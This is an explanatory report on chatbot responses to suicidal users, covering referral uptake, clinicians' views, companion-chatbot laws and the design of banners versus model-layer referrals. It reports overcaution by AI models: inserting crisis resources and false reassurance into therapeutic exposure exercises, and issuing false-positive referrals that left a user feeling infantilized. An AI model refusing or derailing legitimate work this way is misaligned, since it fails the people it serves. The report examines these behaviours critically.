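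The survey can't show that the chatbots caused these steps. Its participants had all used AI in a crisis, and 79 percent of them were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four participants described active suicidal thoughts, so the survey is weak evidence about the people in most danger.

Uptake is low outside chatbots too. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. Seventy percent score high, but fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had already found the helpline's site, so a link in a chatbot probably wouldn't do much better.

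Referrals from a trained person seem to work more often. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* examined krisenchat, where professionals counsel children and young adults by text message. Of 247 users, 120 said they had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* cites an American study in which 44 percent of callers referred by a crisis line went on to use mental health care. People's attitudes, cost and practical obstacles held the others back.

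These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the chatbot survey, since the groups differ and the studies count different actions. But krisenchat's counsellors refer only about 28 percent of users, after listening to them. A banner or a referral in a model's first reply comes before anyone has listened to the user.

Software can't easily tell whether a referral succeeded. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call 988, then reported being in an ambulance and later in hospital, but kept typing to ChatGPT throughout. The model responded encouragingly to each update.

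### Clinicians' views of automatic referral

*Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the participants. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and the users rated them 3.64. The professionals' average was close to neutral, although many of the professionals interviewed supported referral.

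The professionals' main argument for deferring was that a chatbot should do no harm. Nobody can predict how a person in crisis will read a chatbot's reply, and the chatbot can't see the person's face or hear their voice. One professional concluded that "the best thing is just to defer in that moment". A user who had been angry at a referral later decided it was right, but he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre.

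Professionals also objected. One thought that a crisis number alone could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even a machine didn't want to help. Therapists also upset clients when they escalate a case, but they can usually work to restore trust afterwards, and a chatbot that has stopped discussing the subject can't.

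Some users had practical reasons to avoid a hotline. One feared that calling 988 could bring police to their home, which can happen in the United States when a crisis line judges that someone is in immediate danger. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired and was advised to see a doctor. That referral was a false positive, and it made him feel "infantilized" and watched.

Automatic referral can also disrupt treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on exercises from two established therapies. In one, prolonged exposure, a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory so that it gradually becomes less distressing. The models often interrupted this with calming techniques, false reassurance or crisis resources. They scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the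 most severe cases three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

This is a good argument against using a general chatbot's safety rules in a therapy product. It applies less to someone alone at night with no therapist or treatment plan, for whom an unnecessary hotline number does little harm. A panel of language models did the scoring, so clinicians need to confirm the numbers.

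Most of the professionals' proposals fall between always referring the user to other help and never doing so. A chatbot could ask whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, as clinicians do, and respond more urgently as the danger rises. It could give the person some control by asking which of two services they would rather use. The experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested asking whether the person has somebody they could see tomorrow, or helping them practise what to say.

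A banner can offer two services, but the others require a model that can follow the conversation. The banner's advantage is that everyone can see it is standard text. One user in *Beyond the Single Turn* preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones because the gentle ones mixed "boilerplate language" into a voice she had come to trust. If the wrapper shows the helplines separately, the model doesn't have to repeat them in every reply and can focus on the person's situation.

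### What companion chatbot laws require

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only do customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many of these notifications they issued. New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025.

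The duties fall on the company, which can choose the layer that meets them. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in the first reply in 99.7 percent of 2,550 scripted conversations, which suggests that a trained model could meet most of the referral duty. The other eight conversations had no referral in the first reply. If the same share applied to the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, about 3,800 people a week would not get a referral at first. The number could be higher, because real disclosures are often less direct than scripted ones.

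A banner suits the legal duty better in some ways. The company can set its exact wording, test it separately from the model and count how often it appears, whereas counting a model's referrals means searching its replies. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the app's detection system and banner handle the notification, and Claude is trained to provide continued support. The detector also responds when someone asks how to help a friend or discusses fiction with suicide as a main theme, so a count of banners would include many people who were not in danger themselves.

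The model layer should have more of the responsibility for preventing harmful content. A banner doesn't remove a dangerous sentence from the reply below it, so the company needs training that stays effective over a long conversation, a classifier that can block the reply, or both.

*Beyond the Single Turn* warns that such laws may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but fit the person badly. Regulators also can't tell from the number of notifications whether anyone contacted a service. Neither state's referral rule covers what should happen after the user declines. During the two hours when Claude's app hides the banner, any further encouragement to seek help has to come from the model. Regulators could ask companies to test the app itself during that period, with users who keep saying no.
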